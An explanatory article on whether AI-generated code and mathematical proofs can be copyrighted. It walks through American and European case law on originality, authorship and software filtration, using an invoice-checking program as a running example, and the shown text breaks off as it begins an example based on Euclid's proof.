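# Copyright and authorship in AI-generated code and mathematics

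## What copyright protects and who counts as an author

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute a *work*, such as a piece of writing, music, art or software. It initially belongs to the author, lasts for a limited time, and covers the form the author gives an idea, not the idea itself. Computer programs and the text of mathematical proofs both qualify as works in the United States and the European Union. Until recently, it could be assumed that a person had written them. AI systems now write a good deal of both, so courts, companies and mathematicians have to settle whether such material has an author, who that author is, and what follows if it has none.

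Suppose a programmer at a company wants a program that flags supplier invoices the company has already paid. She describes it in one paragraph to an AI agent, a system that can create files and run programs as well as reply in text. The agent writes about 3,000 lines of code, tests them and fixes what fails. She tries the program on last month's invoices, finds that it works, and changes nothing. The company starts selling it. A rival gets hold of the source code and sells a copy under another name. When the company complains, the rival answers that a machine wrote the program, so anyone may copy it.

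People already give this answer about other kinds of AI output. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, describes social media users who respond to a successful AI-made video or picture by announcing that they will copy it "because it has no copyright". The answer runs together three questions:

- Protectability: is the copied material expression of a kind that copyright can cover?
- Authorship: did a human being author it?
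- Ownership: if a copyright exists, who holds it?

These questions can have different answers for the same work. A mathematician who writes down a new formula by hand is certainly its source, but copyright does not cover the formula. An AI system may produce a short story that copyright would certainly cover if a person had written it. A salaried programmer may write an original program unaided and own none of it. The company in the example has to succeed on all three points to prevail over its rival.

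### Expression, and the American threshold

The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the federal copyright statute, defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions used in a computer to bring about a certain result. Its definition of "literary works" covers anything expressed in words, numbers or other symbols, regardless of literary merit, so source code and proofs fall into the same category as novels. A formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step, arguably fits both definitions.

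Copyright also requires *fixation*, which means that the author, or someone acting with the author's authority, has put the work into a form stable enough for others to perceive or copy it for more than a passing moment. A saved file is enough. Where a work grows over time, the portion fixed at any given moment is the work as of that moment, and each version is a separate work. A program revised daily is therefore a series of works, which matters if a person wrote one version and a machine wrote the next. The definition assumes that an author fixed the work or authorized someone else to, so if the invoice program has no author, it is not obvious that anyone has fixed it in the statutory sense. Answering the authorship question resolves this problem.

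*Expression* is the particular form in which someone puts an idea. Congress excluded ideas, procedures, processes, systems, methods of operation, concepts, principles and discoveries from copyright, whatever form they take. The Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity that promotes software its users may study and change, gives an example in *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026). Lions loosely acting out *Hamlet* is an idea, and the film *The Lion King* is an expression of it. Likewise, anyone may use the method of catching duplicate invoices by comparing supplier, date and amount. The rival could have studied that method and written a new program that uses it.

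Some ideas can be expressed in only one or a few ways. A function that returns the larger of two numbers looks much the same whoever writes it, so a copyright in those few lines would in effect be a copyright in the idea. Under the *merger* doctrine, copyright does not protect such expression. American courts apply exclusions like this one to software by filtration, removing the unprotected parts of a program before they judge what copyright covers.

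What remains must be *original*. The leading American decision on originality is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in northwest Kansas, published white pages with about 7,700 listings. Feist was compiling a regional directory of 46,878 listings and asked Rural for a licence. Rural refused, and Feist used the listings anyway. In the finished directory, 1,309 entries were identical to Rural's, including four for fictitious people whom Rural had planted to catch copiers. Two lower courts found for Rural, but the Supreme Court reversed.

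Justice O'Connor's opinion set two conditions for originality. The author must have created the work independently, without copying it, and the work must show at least a minimal degree of creativity. The second condition is easy to meet, since "even a slight amount will suffice." The work need not be novel. If two poets independently compose identical poems, each poem is original and each poet has a copyright. Rural's listings still failed because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, which a compiler finds rather than creates, and because readers expect a directory to be in alphabetical order.

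Rural had worked to gather its data, and some earlier courts would have granted it copyright for that work. In 1922 a federal appeals court reasoned that a man who walks through a town writing down the inhabitants' names and addresses is the author of what he collects. O'Connor rejected this "sweat of the brow" doctrine, writing that copyright's primary purpose is to promote the progress of knowledge, not to reward labour. She also grounded the originality requirement in the Constitution, which empowers Congress to grant rights to "Authors" in their "Writings", so the requirement does not depend on the wording of any one statute.

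A program of three thousand lines, like the invoice program, will nearly always contain enough choices of structure, naming and sequence to meet *Feist*'s low standard of originality, if a person made those choices. But under *Feist*, neither the hours someone spends instructing an AI system nor the money spent on computing can create a copyright. A plaintiff must also prove both ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work, so a copyright in the whole program would not protect a standard routine inside it.

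*Feist* requires a work to originate with its author, but in 1991 the justices had no occasion to ask whether the originator could be a machine. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the government's position that copyright requires human authorship. The courts took the same view in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which the Supreme Court declined to review in March 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. Material is in the *public domain* when nobody holds copyright in it, and anyone may copy it. Facts have always been in the public domain, and old books enter it when their copyright expires. If the invoice program has no author, it is also in the public domain, and the rival is right.

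### The European threshold

The European standard for copyright protection comes from *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), in which the European Court of Justice considered whether copying eleven words could infringe copyright. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring firm, scanned newspapers, searched them for its clients' keywords and printed each keyword with the five words on either side. The court held that copyright applies only to something original in the sense that it is "its author's own intellectual creation". European legislators had used nearly the same phrase for computer programs in 1991, adding that no other criterion applied. Copyright doesn't protect single words, but an author can show creativity in choosing, ordering and combining them, so even an eleven-word extract may be protected. The same reasoning suggests that no one can own a keyword of a programming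 language, though copyright may protect a sequence of statements.

Two years later, in *Painer* (2011), the European Court of Justice held that a creation is the author's own if it reflects the author's personality, which it does when the author has made free and creative choices. Ms Painer, a photographer, had objected when newspapers published a photo-fit based on one of her portraits. The newspapers argued that a realistic portrait leaves the photographer little freedom. The court answered that a portrait photographer chooses the background, pose, lighting, framing and angle, and can give the picture a "personal touch" through those choices. A portrait that qualifies is protected no less than any other photograph.

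The CJEU restated the test in December 2025, in two joined cases about dining tables and modular furniture. According to the court's press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), choices dictated by technical or other constraints are not free and creative, and even a free choice counts only if it leaves the imprint of the author's personality on the object. *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025), a summary on the case-law site IPPT, adds that a court may not presume that free choices were creative and must find and identify the creative choices itself. This procedural point may matter more for software.

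Constraints of this kind, such as the format of the incoming data, the conventions of the language or the need for speed, determine a good part of any program. A claimant in Europe would have to identify the choices that were still open and show something personal in them. This looks more demanding than the American test, which requires only a slight amount of creativity, although a long program written by hand should ordinarily pass both. The European test also bears more directly on AI, because it requires the work to reflect its author's personality. When the only human contribution to three thousand lines of code was a paragraph about invoices, it is hard to see whose personality the code reflects.

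### Author, owner, licensee and the name on the paper

Under *Chapter 2* of the statute, as the U.S. Copyright Office publishes it, copyright initially belongs to the author, and joint authors are co-owners. The main exception is the *work made for hire*. When an employee prepares a work within the scope of the job, the employer owns the copyright and also counts as the legal author. The programmer in the invoice example was doing her job, so if the program has a human author at all, its legal author is the company.

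A commissioned piece is a work made for hire only if the parties agree to this in a signed document and the piece falls into one of nine listed categories, which include translations, atlases and answer material for tests. Computer programs are not on the list, so a freelance programmer usually remains the author of a stand-alone program, and a client who wants the copyright needs a written transfer signed by the programmer. Work-for-hire status also affects how long copyright lasts. According to the Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*, an individual's copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, while copyright in a work made for hire lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever is shorter.

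A *licensee* has permission to do something that only the owner could otherwise do. American law treats an exclusive licence as a transfer of ownership, so its holder owns the licensed right. A nonexclusive licence, such as the one that comes with most software, does not transfer ownership. Possessing a copy does not give someone a licence, so the rival gains no rights from having the source code on a disk.

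Paying for a program and explaining what it should do does not make the client its author. The Copyright Office cites *S.O.S., Inc. v. Payday, Inc.* (1989), in which a federal appeals court compared the person who supplies the idea for a program to the person who supplies the disk that stores it, and held that neither is an author. Of the older cases the Office cites, this is among the closest to the programmer and her agent. The comparison is imperfect because a human programmer wrote the code in *Payday*, so the program still had an author even though the client was not one.

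Credit on a publication is separate from copyright. Journals and academic fields decide by their own customs whose names go on a paper. A paper may list a laboratory head who wrote none of it and omit a ghostwriter who wrote all of it. In mathematics, credit goes mainly to whoever found the result and the argument for it, but copyright protects neither the result nor the argument. Someone can therefore deserve credit for a theorem while a publisher owns the copyright in the article that proves it.

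None of these positions depends on registration, because copyright arises as soon as a work is fixed, with no form or fee. In the United States, however, the owner of an American work must register it, or be refused registration, before suing. The invoice company would therefore face the authorship question at the Copyright Office before it could sue. *Copyright in General*, published by the Copyright Office, lists other advantages of registration. The owner may be eligible for statutory damages and attorney's fees, and a certificate issued within five years of publication is prima facie evidence in court, which the other side must then rebut.

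### How AI systems produce code and proofs

How much a person contributes varies greatly with how the system works. In completion, the oldest of the current methods, a programmer types in an editor, the system proposes the rest of the line or function, and the programmer accepts the proposal, edits it or ignores it. The overall design is still the programmer's, and human and machine text may alternate every few words. In a chat, the programmer describes a task in a *prompt*, an instruction to an AI system, usually in words. The system returns a block of code, and the programmer pastes it into the project or asks for changes.

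A coding agent reads the existing files, plans the work, writes code across many files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours. The person may only state the purpose at the start and judge the result at the end. Programmers call it "vibe coding" when they accept such results after reading little or none of the code.

Proofs come about in similar ways. A mathematician may work through an argument in a chat and receive a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, which someone then has to check. Other systems search for a formal proof, starting from the theorem stated in Lean and proposing one step at a time. Lean checks whether each step is valid and shows what remains to prove. The system then continues from there or backs up and tries another route, until nothing remains. Lean guarantees that the finished proof establishes the statement as written in Lean.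 A person still has to confirm that this statement means what mathematicians take the theorem to mean, but nobody needs to read the proof, which can run to thousands of lines.

In all these methods, the person has only loose control over the exact wording. The Copyright Office notes that the same prompt can produce different outputs, which may leave out things the user specified and include things the user did not. It adds that even expert researchers have limited ability to predict what a given model will do. Some systems let the user get nearly the same output again by fixing a "seed", a number that starts the process, but a user who does this has still not chosen the words.

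Material is *AI-generated* if an AI system determined its expression. A work is *AI-assisted* if a human made it with AI help, however much each contributed. The Copyright Office similarly distinguishes AI that assists an author from AI that stands in for human creativity, based on how someone uses a system, regardless of its type. Commenters told the Office that programmers have long used automated tools to find errors, restructure code and translate it between programming languages. In the Office's view, getting ideas from a chatbot should not affect the copyright if the author then writes the text alone, without incorporating any of the chatbot's output.

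The invoice program as described is entirely AI-generated, unless one paragraph of instructions is enough to make the programmer the author of its expression. If she had written the matching routine herself and reworked half of the agent's files, the program would be an AI-assisted work containing AI-generated material, and authorship would have to be decided separately for each part. The answer might then depend on whether anyone had recorded who wrote what. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* describes companies that now document their engineers' contributions, keep people involved in the most valuable projects, and rely more on trade secrets, which protect code only while it stays secret.

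## How much of a computer program copyright protects

If the programmer in the invoice example had written all 3,000 lines herself, her company would certainly hold a copyright, but the rival could still have taken a good deal from the program without infringing it. The company therefore loses no protection for that material by using AI to generate the code.

### Why a program counts as a literary work

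In 1974 Congress set up the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) to advise it on computers and photocopying. The commission reported in July 1978. *Computer Programs*, the chapter of its report that argues for copyright in software, makes a mainly economic case. Writing a program costs far more than copying it. If anyone may copy it, the developer has to recover the whole cost from the first sale, find a government or foundation to pay, or give the program away. Copyright lets the developer spread the cost over many sales. Copying the ridged brass wheel in a nineteenth-century music box meant making another wheel, so nobody had needed a law against it. A reel of magnetic tape could be copied cheaply, whether it held a Chopin étude or a payroll program.

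This shows that programs need some protection, but not that copyright should provide it. To justify copyright, CONTU relied on the fact that a program is written down and that a person can read and follow its instructions. CONTU's *Scope of Copyright in Programs* compares a program to the rules of a game. The owner of the copyright in the rules can stop others from reprinting them, but not from playing the game. Similarly, anyone may make a computer carry out the same process as a copyrighted program if they write their own instructions and no patent covers the process.

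CONTU recognised two limits on protection. Some instructions are too trivial to protect, and its example was "apply hook to wall". Others may also copy particular instructions when those instructions are the only essential means of doing a task, which is the merger doctrine applied to code. The commissioners did not expect this to happen often. Dan McCracken, vice-president of the Association for Computing Machinery, had told them that there are infinitely many ways to write a program in principle, and "in practice dozens, hundreds". When a commissioner asked whether some of these would run more efficiently than others, he replied, "Perhaps." Courts later gave efficiency much more weight than CONTU did.

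One commissioner, the novelist John Hersey, argued in *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey* that copyright was the wrong law for software. He accepted that a programmer's notes and flow charts are writings, but he considered the finished program a machine part because it does a job rather than explaining to a person how to do it, as printed instructions do. He compared the program to a cam, a shaped piece of metal that controls a drill's movement. The cam makes the drill advance quickly, pull back to clear the chips, advance more slowly and stop at the right depth. Someone worked out and wrote down those instructions before making the cam, but nobody would call the cam a literary work.

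Hersey also relied on testimony from J.C.R. Licklider, a computer scientist at MIT. Licklider said that programmers who adapt a program care about what it does and "don't care a thing for the particulars of the expression". If nobody values the wording of a program, a copyright in the wording is worth having only if it also stops others from using the function, which Congress had put outside copyright. Hersey warned that copyright would become a covert way to protect ideas.

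He doubted that the industry needed it in any case. The commission had heard of no software piracy that other laws could not deal with. Owners had registered only 1,205 programs between 1964 and the start of 1977, while programmers were writing about a million a year. IBM and Burroughs owned 971 of the registered programs.

The figures on registration are out of date because they predate the mass market in packaged software. The cam comparison also works better for *object code*, the ones and zeros that the machine runs, than for *source code*, which programmers read and revise. Licklider's point has held up better, since in much of the later case law courts can be read as trying to protect the wording of a program without protecting what it does.

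Congress followed the majority in 1980, when it added the definition of a computer program to the copyright statute and left the exclusion of processes and methods of operation unchanged. The European Union took much the same position in its Software Directive of 1991, now Directive 2009/24/EC. As the French law firm Dreyfus explains, the directive requires member states to protect "the expression in any form of a computer program", which includes source code, object code and preparatory design material. It does not cover elements whose form follows entirely from technical constraints, such as a standardised compression protocol.

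### From Whelan to Altai

Both systems clearly forbid copying a program word for word. Someone who copies every scene of a novel but changes the words is still liable, and in the 1980s software companies began to make the same argument about programs. They claimed copyright in a program's structure, meaning how it is divided into modules and how those modules exchange information. American courts call a program's code its *literal* element, and its structure and other features beyond the code its *nonliteral* elements.

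The ruling that gave software companies the broadest protection was *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), about a program for running dental laboratories. The Third Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, held that the idea of a program is its purpose, and that everything not necessary to that purpose is expression. It defined the idea in this case as the efficient management of a dental laboratory. A program that does this can be organised in many ways, so nearly all of the structure counted as expression. Under the same rule, the idea of the invoice program would be catching duplicate invoices. Even the method of comparing supplier, date and amount might count as expression, because other methods would also catch duplicates.

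Six years later another appeals court, the Second Circuit, rejected this approach in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992). Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the program's requests into a form that the computer's operating system could use. Claude Arney, a programmer who had worked on ADAPTER, left for Altai in 1984 and took the source code with him. He used it to write a similar component called OSCAR, copying about 30 percent of OSCAR's code from ADAPTER. Altai's management apparently learned of this only when Computer Associates sued in 1988. Altai then locked Arney's copy away and had eight programmers who had not worked on the earlier version rewrite OSCAR, which took about six months.

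Altai accepted liability for the copied version and an award of $364,444. The appeal was about the rewritten version, which shared almost no code with ADAPTER but, according to Computer Associates, still had its structure. The Second Circuit thought the *Whelan* court was wrong to assume that a program contains a single idea, because each subroutine does its own job and so has its own idea. It therefore set out a three-step procedure.

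In the abstraction step, the court breaks the plaintiff's program into increasingly general levels of description, retracing the designer's steps in reverse. It starts with the code and moves up through the modules and their connections to the program's overall purpose.

In the filtration step, the court removes ideas at each level, and then whatever the programmer had little real freedom to choose. This includes structure dictated by efficiency. A task might have a hundred possible solutions, but if only one or two are efficient, those have merged with the idea and are removed too. The judges compared efficient programming to finding the most concise logical proof. They also reasoned that competent programmers working independently will often arrive at the same efficient design, so this kind of similarity is weak evidence of copying.

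The court also removes anything the programmer had to include because of outside factors, such as the hardware, compatibility with other programs, the needs of the customer's industry and accepted programming practice. Similarly, nobody can own the stock scenes of a genre in fiction, and an earlier case held that any author writing about Nazi Germany may include a beer hall. Finally, the court removes material from the public domain, including code that programmers share freely.

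**Comparison.** The court looks at the defendant's program only at this step. It asks whether the defendant copied any of the remaining expression, and how important the copied part is to the plaintiff's program as a whole.

In *Altai*, very little was left. The operating system determined which services both programs requested from it, and the organisation charts were too simple and obvious to protect. A few lists of the information passed between modules resembled protected parts of ADAPTER, but they contributed too little to the whole program to show infringement, so Altai won on copyright. Computer Associates had argued that companies would invest less in software without broad protection. The court answered that under *Feist* investment does not earn a copyright. But it revived a claim that Altai had misused trade secrets, since trade secret law can protect ideas and processes that copyright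 does not.

### The test applied to twelve lines

The invoice program might contain a Python function like the one below. In this example, a person wrote it by hand.

```python
def find_duplicates(invoices, window=45):
    # An honest supplier bills once. A tired one bills twice,
    # and usually before the first payment has cleared.
    seen = {}
    suspects = []
    for inv in sorted(invoices, key=lambda i: i["InvoiceDate"]):
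        pair = (inv["SupplierID"], inv["GrossAmount"])
        earlier = seen.get(pair)
        if earlier and (inv["InvoiceDate"] - earlier["InvoiceDate"]).days <= window:
            suspects.append((earlier, inv))
        seen[pair] = inv
    return suspects
```

The function sorts the invoices by date and goes through them one at a time. For each combination of supplier and amount, it stores the latest invoice. When the same combination appears again within 45 days, it adds both to a list of suspect invoices.

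Abstraction gives four levels. The lowest is the twelve lines as written. The second is the sequence of steps: sort, look up, compare, record. The third is the rule that two invoices are suspicious if they share a supplier and an amount and are at most 45 days apart. The highest is the purpose, to avoid paying the same bill twice. The table shows what filtration would probably do to each part. It uses "common stock" for both standard programming practice, which *Altai* treats as an outside factor, and freely shared material.

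| Part of the function | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose, and the rule about supplier, amount and 45 days | Removed as idea | It is a method of detecting duplicates, and anyone may use it |
| Sorting once and storing each supplier and amount for quick lookup | Removed for efficiency | 10,000 invoices need 10,000 lookups, while comparing every pair takes almost 50 million comparisons |
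| `InvoiceDate`, `SupplierID`, `GrossAmount` | Removed as external constraint | The names have to match the labels in the company's accounting data |
| `for`, `sorted`, `get`, `days` | Removed as external constraint | Python and its standard library fix the spelling |
| Starting an empty list, filling it in a loop and returning it | Removed as common stock | Beginners learn this pattern in their first weeks |
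| Names such as `seen` and `suspects` | Mostly removed as common stock | They are single words, and conventional or nearly so |
| The two-sentence comment | Remains | The programmer could have written almost anything here, or nothing |

The computer scientist Philip Greenspun filters real programs in the same way. He would filter out a call to a standard library if the library offers no other way to do the task. He would also filter out the use of a relational database in software for a big company, because the industry demands one.

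A lawyer for the programmer would challenge the efficiency row, because the programmer could have used a database for the sorting and matching or grouped the invoices by supplier first, and either would have been fast enough. The outcome would then depend on how many good alternatives a court requires before it stops treating a choice as forced, which *Altai* does not specify. Another objection is that the table applies the procedure to individual lines, although the Second Circuit designed it for structure. The lines are still subject to merger, because CONTU had already applied merger to the instructions themselves.

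Even if the lawyer wins that argument, the clearest piece of expression in the function is a comment that the computer ignores. This is a problem for the view that copyright rewards the useful part of programming. Copyright may still protect more of the program as a whole. A program of 3,000 lines has room for 250 functions of this length, and someone had to decide which functions to have, how to divide the work among them, what each should return and how to order them. Some of those decisions were forced, but very probably not all of them.

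### Commands, interfaces and languages

A competitor often wants its product to respond to the commands that customers already know, and has no use for the source code. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), Borland had copied the words and arrangement of the menu commands in the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 but had written its own code to run them. The First Circuit held that the menus were a method of operation, like the buttons on a video recorder, so copyright did not cover them, however much creativity had gone into choosing them. Under this reasoning, a court does not need to filter protected elements of the menus from unprotected ones. The Supreme Court split evenly on the appeal in 1996, which left the decision standing but did not make it binding in other circuits.

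In *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021), the Supreme Court faced the same question about commands for programmers. The Java platform includes a large library of prewritten code for many tasks. For example, a programmer can type `java.lang.Math.max(4, 6)` to get the larger of the two numbers. The library's *implementing code* performs the task, while its *declaring code* names the task and places it in the library so that the command can call it. When Google built its Android platform for phones, it wrote its own implementing code and millions of other lines. But it copied roughly 11,500 lines of Java's declaring code, covering 37 groups of tasks called packages, so that programmers could keep using the commands they knew.

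The trial judge held that copyright did not cover this material because it was a system or method of operation. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, heard the appeal because the suit had originally included patent claims. It reversed in 2014, reasoning that Google could have named and grouped the tasks in its own way. The Supreme Court declined to decide whether copyright covered the material. It assumed "purely for argument's sake" that it did, and held that Google's copying was *fair use*. Fair use is a defence that permits some unlicensed copying, depending on its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market.

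On the nature of the work, Justice Breyer wrote that the declaring code is, "if copyrightable at all", further from the core of copyright than most programs. It was closely tied to a way of dividing tasks that nobody could own, and much of its value came from the time programmers had spent learning it. He placed implementing code closer to the core. The ruling helps anyone who copies an interface to let people reuse their skills, but does little for someone who copies implementing code. Fair use is still an uncertain defence. Oracle had sued in 2010, and the two lower courts had each changed the outcome more than once or been reversed during the case.

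SAS Institute, which sells software for statistical analysis, brought the same kind of claim in Britain and the United States. Its customers write their analyses in the SAS language, and World Programming sold a cheaper system that could run them. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *EU Court of Justice Upholds Limits of Copyright on Software* (2012), World Programming had studied lawfully acquired copies of the program, and there was no evidence that it had seen the source code. The EU Court of Justice held that copyright in a program does not extend to its functions or its programming language. The British courts, which had referred the question, then found that World Programming had not infringed.

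In 2018 SAS Institute sued World Programming again, in Texas. It claimed copyright in its "Input Formats", the vocabulary and syntax that users type, and its "Output Designs", the form in which results appear, but did not allege that World Programming had copied any code. The trial judge asked SAS Institute to identify the protected expression in these formats and designs. World Programming had produced evidence that a 1976 version of the software was in the public domain and that many of the formats were identical or nearly identical to those in that version. It also showed that the language was free for anyone to use, and its expert listed other unprotected material, such as ordinary tables, graphs, fonts and statistical methods. SAS Institute replied that its system was creative. Its expert had not filtered out any unprotected material, so the judge excluded his report and dismissed the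 case.

The Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal by two votes to one in *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2023). The majority explained that once the owner has produced a registration certificate, the defendant may offer evidence that the copied elements are unprotected. If that evidence is persuasive, the owner has to point to specific elements and show that copyright covers them. The majority wrote that calling the elements creative or observing that "other choices exist" isn't enough.

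Judge Newman dissented, arguing that filtration helps a court compare two programs and that the majority had misused it to decide whether copyright covered a program at all. She also pointed out that a combination of unprotected parts can be protected, as *Feist* allows, and that an appeals court had protected input formats and output reports in *Engineering Dynamics v. Structural Software* (1994). The majority did not deny that an arrangement can be protected, but said SAS Institute had offered no evidence about the arrangement either.

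Crouch (2023), in *Federal Circuit Narrows Scope for Copyrighting Software Function*, called the decision controversial. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed it, arguing that a company whose patent claims fail should not get the same control over a process through copyright. Newman's claim that the ruling made the programs uncopyrightable seems too strong. The appeal did not concern the source code, and SAS Institute lost largely because it refused to do what the judge had asked. Still, the remark about other choices fits poorly with the reasoning in the Oracle case, where the fact that different names were possible counted heavily in Oracle's favour. The Federal Circuit applies the copyright law of the region a case comes from, so the two decisions can formally coexist, but they give software companies conflicting guidance.

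SAS Institute did win an earlier suit against World Programming in North Carolina, in a dispute that also involved a licence agreement. The jury found World Programming liable for fraudulent inducement and unfair trade practices, and the damages came to $79,129,905 after trebling.

### What the company would have owned

If the programmer had written the invoice program by hand, her company would have had good protection against the rival who sold a copy of the source code, because the rival would have taken all the names, comments and arrangement, and some of that would survive any reasonable filtration. Altai did not even contest its liability for a component of which Arney had copied about 30 percent. Changing the variable names or translating the program line by line into another language would probably not have helped the rival much, since copyright can cover structure as well as text.

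Protection would have weakened quickly as the rival's copying moved from the code towards the general design, because the company would have had to prove more about which choices were free. The owner in *SAS Institute* did not try to prove this, and lost. Altai's rewritten program, Borland's menus, Google's declaring code and World Programming's formats did not lead to copyright liability in the end, for different reasons. These four well-known cases are not a fair sample of all disputes, and owners sometimes win, as in *Engineering Dynamics*, but a company would be unwise to build a business on owning the structure of its software.

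If machine authorship removes copyright, it therefore mainly removes the right to stop copies and close imitations of the code, which the company in the example needs. It also removes the power to set conditions for people who use the code, since, as FSFE points out, nobody can attach licence terms to software in which no one holds rights. The company does not lose control of the matching rule, the commands or the file formats, because copyright in a program would seldom, if ever, have given it that control. It may also keep its trade secrets, which do not depend on who wrote the code.

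The size of the loss also depends on how hard it is to write a replacement. In 1989 Altai needed eight programmers and half a year to write a version of OSCAR that did not infringe. Today a rival can give a coding agent a description of what a program does and may have a working substitute within days. Copyright does not prevent this even when a human wrote every line of the original, so AI also lowers the value of copyright in human-written code.

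## Why theorems are free to use and proofs are protected only in their wording

Copyright gives a mathematician less than it gives a programmer. If a company's employee writes an invoice program, the company holds a copyright in the source code, which is what it sells. Other mathematicians want a theorem and the argument for it, and copyright covers neither. Lawmakers and courts settled this long before AI systems could prove theorems. When an AI system proves one, the only possible copyright is in the wording of the proof.

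### How the law excludes mathematics

In the United States, section 102(b) of the Copyright Act lists the things that copyright cannot cover, among them ideas, procedures, principles and discoveries, whatever form an author presents them in. The list does not mention mathematics, but a theorem is a principle or a discovery, and a way of proving it is a procedure or at least an idea. Because the form makes no difference, nobody can own a theorem by restating it in symbols, in a diagram or in Lean.

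Article 9(2) of the *TRIPS Agreement*, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, limits copyright to expressions and excludes "ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such". The words "as such" leave room for copyright in a text about mathematics. Article 10 requires member states to protect computer programs as literary works. A formal proof is a mathematical argument written as code, so both articles are relevant to it.

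The U.S. Copyright Office (2021) applies the rule in its *Compendium*, the manual its examiners follow, which bars them from registering "mathematical principles, formulas, algorithms, or equations". They also cannot register facts, or false conclusions that someone asserts as fact, so a mathematician whose theorem turns out to be false cannot claim copyright in it by calling it fiction. An earlier notice from the Office, *Computing and Measuring Devices*, extended the exclusion to the lines and numbers printed on a slide rule, because the underlying formula dictates where they go.

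An examiner may still register an article that explains a theorem, but the registration covers only the explanation. The U.S. Copyright Office's circular *Works Not Protected by Copyright* suggests how much explanation is needed. It gives the example of a recipe for Caesar salad dressing with eleven ingredients and three short instructions, which the Office would refuse to register. A recipe that creatively explains how or why to do something may qualify. A terse proof is much like the salad dressing recipe, since it lists what the reader may assume and then gives a few directions.

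### The bookkeeper and the engineer

Much of section 102(b) goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baker v. Selden* (1879). In 1859 Charles Selden copyrighted a book about a bookkeeping system he had devised, with an essay explaining the system and a set of blank forms with ruled lines and headings. The system gave the same results as double-entry bookkeeping but showed a whole day, week or month on one page or two facing pages. Baker sold account books that worked on much the same plan but with different column arrangements and headings. Selden had died by then, and the heir to his copyright sued Baker and won in the lower court.

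Justice Bradley held that anyone could use Selden's system, because Selden had no patent on it, and could rule the same lines if the system required them. Selden's heir had argued that nobody could use the system without ruling substantially the same lines, so anyone who used it was copying the book. Bradley wrote that letting an author own the method a book describes would be "a surprise and a fraud upon the public", because nobody examines a book for new ideas, whereas the Patent Office examines an invention before it grants an exclusive right.

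Bradley applied the same reasoning to mathematics. The copyright in "a work on mathematical science" does not let its author stop an engineer from using its methods or the diagrams that explain them. In an early form of the merger doctrine, he treated diagrams that the engineer needs in order to use the method as "necessary incidents to the art", which belong to the public along with it.

Bradley, however, gave the public those diagrams only for practical application, not for publication in other works that explain the same art. An author who copied Selden's explanations into a competing textbook would still infringe. This limit restricts mathematicians more than engineers, who apply a formula by building something, because a mathematician usually applies a proof by publishing another one. Read literally, *Baker* gives a mathematician who reprints a diagram in a paper much less freedom than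 an engineer who redraws it.

### Equations without an owner

The Seventh Circuit's *Ho v. Taflove* (2011) concerned this kind of academic reuse. In 1998 Seng-Tiong Ho, an engineering professor at Northwestern University, devised a mathematical model of how electrons behave in certain optical devices. The derivations filled 69 pages. Shi-Hui Chang, one of his graduate students, moved to Allen Taflove's research group in 2002. Chang and Taflove then published a symposium paper and a journal article describing the model. They credited neither Ho nor Yingyan Huang, a student of Ho's whose thesis contained some of the figures. Ho found out in 2004, when a journal rejected his paper because the symposium paper had already covered the topic.

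Ho and Huang sued, listing 33 copied items, of which 55 percent were text, 30 percent equations and 15 percent figures. They argued that the model was a kind of fiction because it described reality under hypothetical conditions. They had told the trial court that it was a creative expression of a scientific phenomenon, as Mickey Mouse is of a mouse. But Ho's side had conceded that the model's value lay in how accurately it mimicked nature. The judges rejected the fiction argument and treated the model as an idea that embodied newly discovered scientific principles.

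Taflove and Chang also argued merger, saying that the equations, figures and text were the only ways, or among the few ways, to express the model. Ho and Huang had offered the trial court no alternatives, so the judges concluded that the model required these equations and figures. They added that rearranging an equation algebraically does not change its substance. On this reasoning, it is hard to see what evidence could have secured copyright protection for the equations, since a rearranged version counts as the same equation and one with a different substance would presumably express a different model.

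The judges called the text "a more difficult question". An earlier decision of the same court had recognised that Einstein's articles on relativity were original works even though nobody could own E=mc². Ho and Huang lost on the text largely because they said they cared about the substance and not the presentation, and because they produced examples of other possible wordings only after the trial judge had ruled against them. *Ho* is therefore good authority against owning equations but weak authority on scientific prose, which made up more than half of the claim.

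The *Ho* judges also relied on the fact that the model described nature. A pure mathematician might object that mathematicians create their objects, so prime numbers are not like electrons. *Baker* makes that question less important here, because Selden had certainly invented his bookkeeping system and still could not own it through copyright.

The ruling closest to the subject of proofs comes from Japan's Osaka High Court (1994). A researcher had worked on the mathematics of brain waves with an assistant professor at Kyoto University and others. When the professor published related papers without naming the researcher, the researcher sued for five million yen and the publication of apologies. The court dismissed the claim. It accepted that the group's earlier documents were works, but held that the process of solving a mathematical proposition is the idea such a work expresses. Copyright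 could cover a creative way of presenting that process, but not the process or its equations. The two sets of papers shared only one passage, a sentence in an abstract announcing the result, and the judges did not find it particularly creative.

The Osaka judges did not need the merger doctrine to reach this result. Merger depends on how many ways an idea can be expressed, which a claimant can dispute with evidence. If the argument of a proof is itself an idea, copyright does not protect it, however many ways there are to express it.

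### Euclid's proof in three versions

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers is about 2,300 years old, so nobody owns any part of it. Suppose instead that a mathematician found it last month and published it in three versions. The first is the kind that appears in lecture notes:

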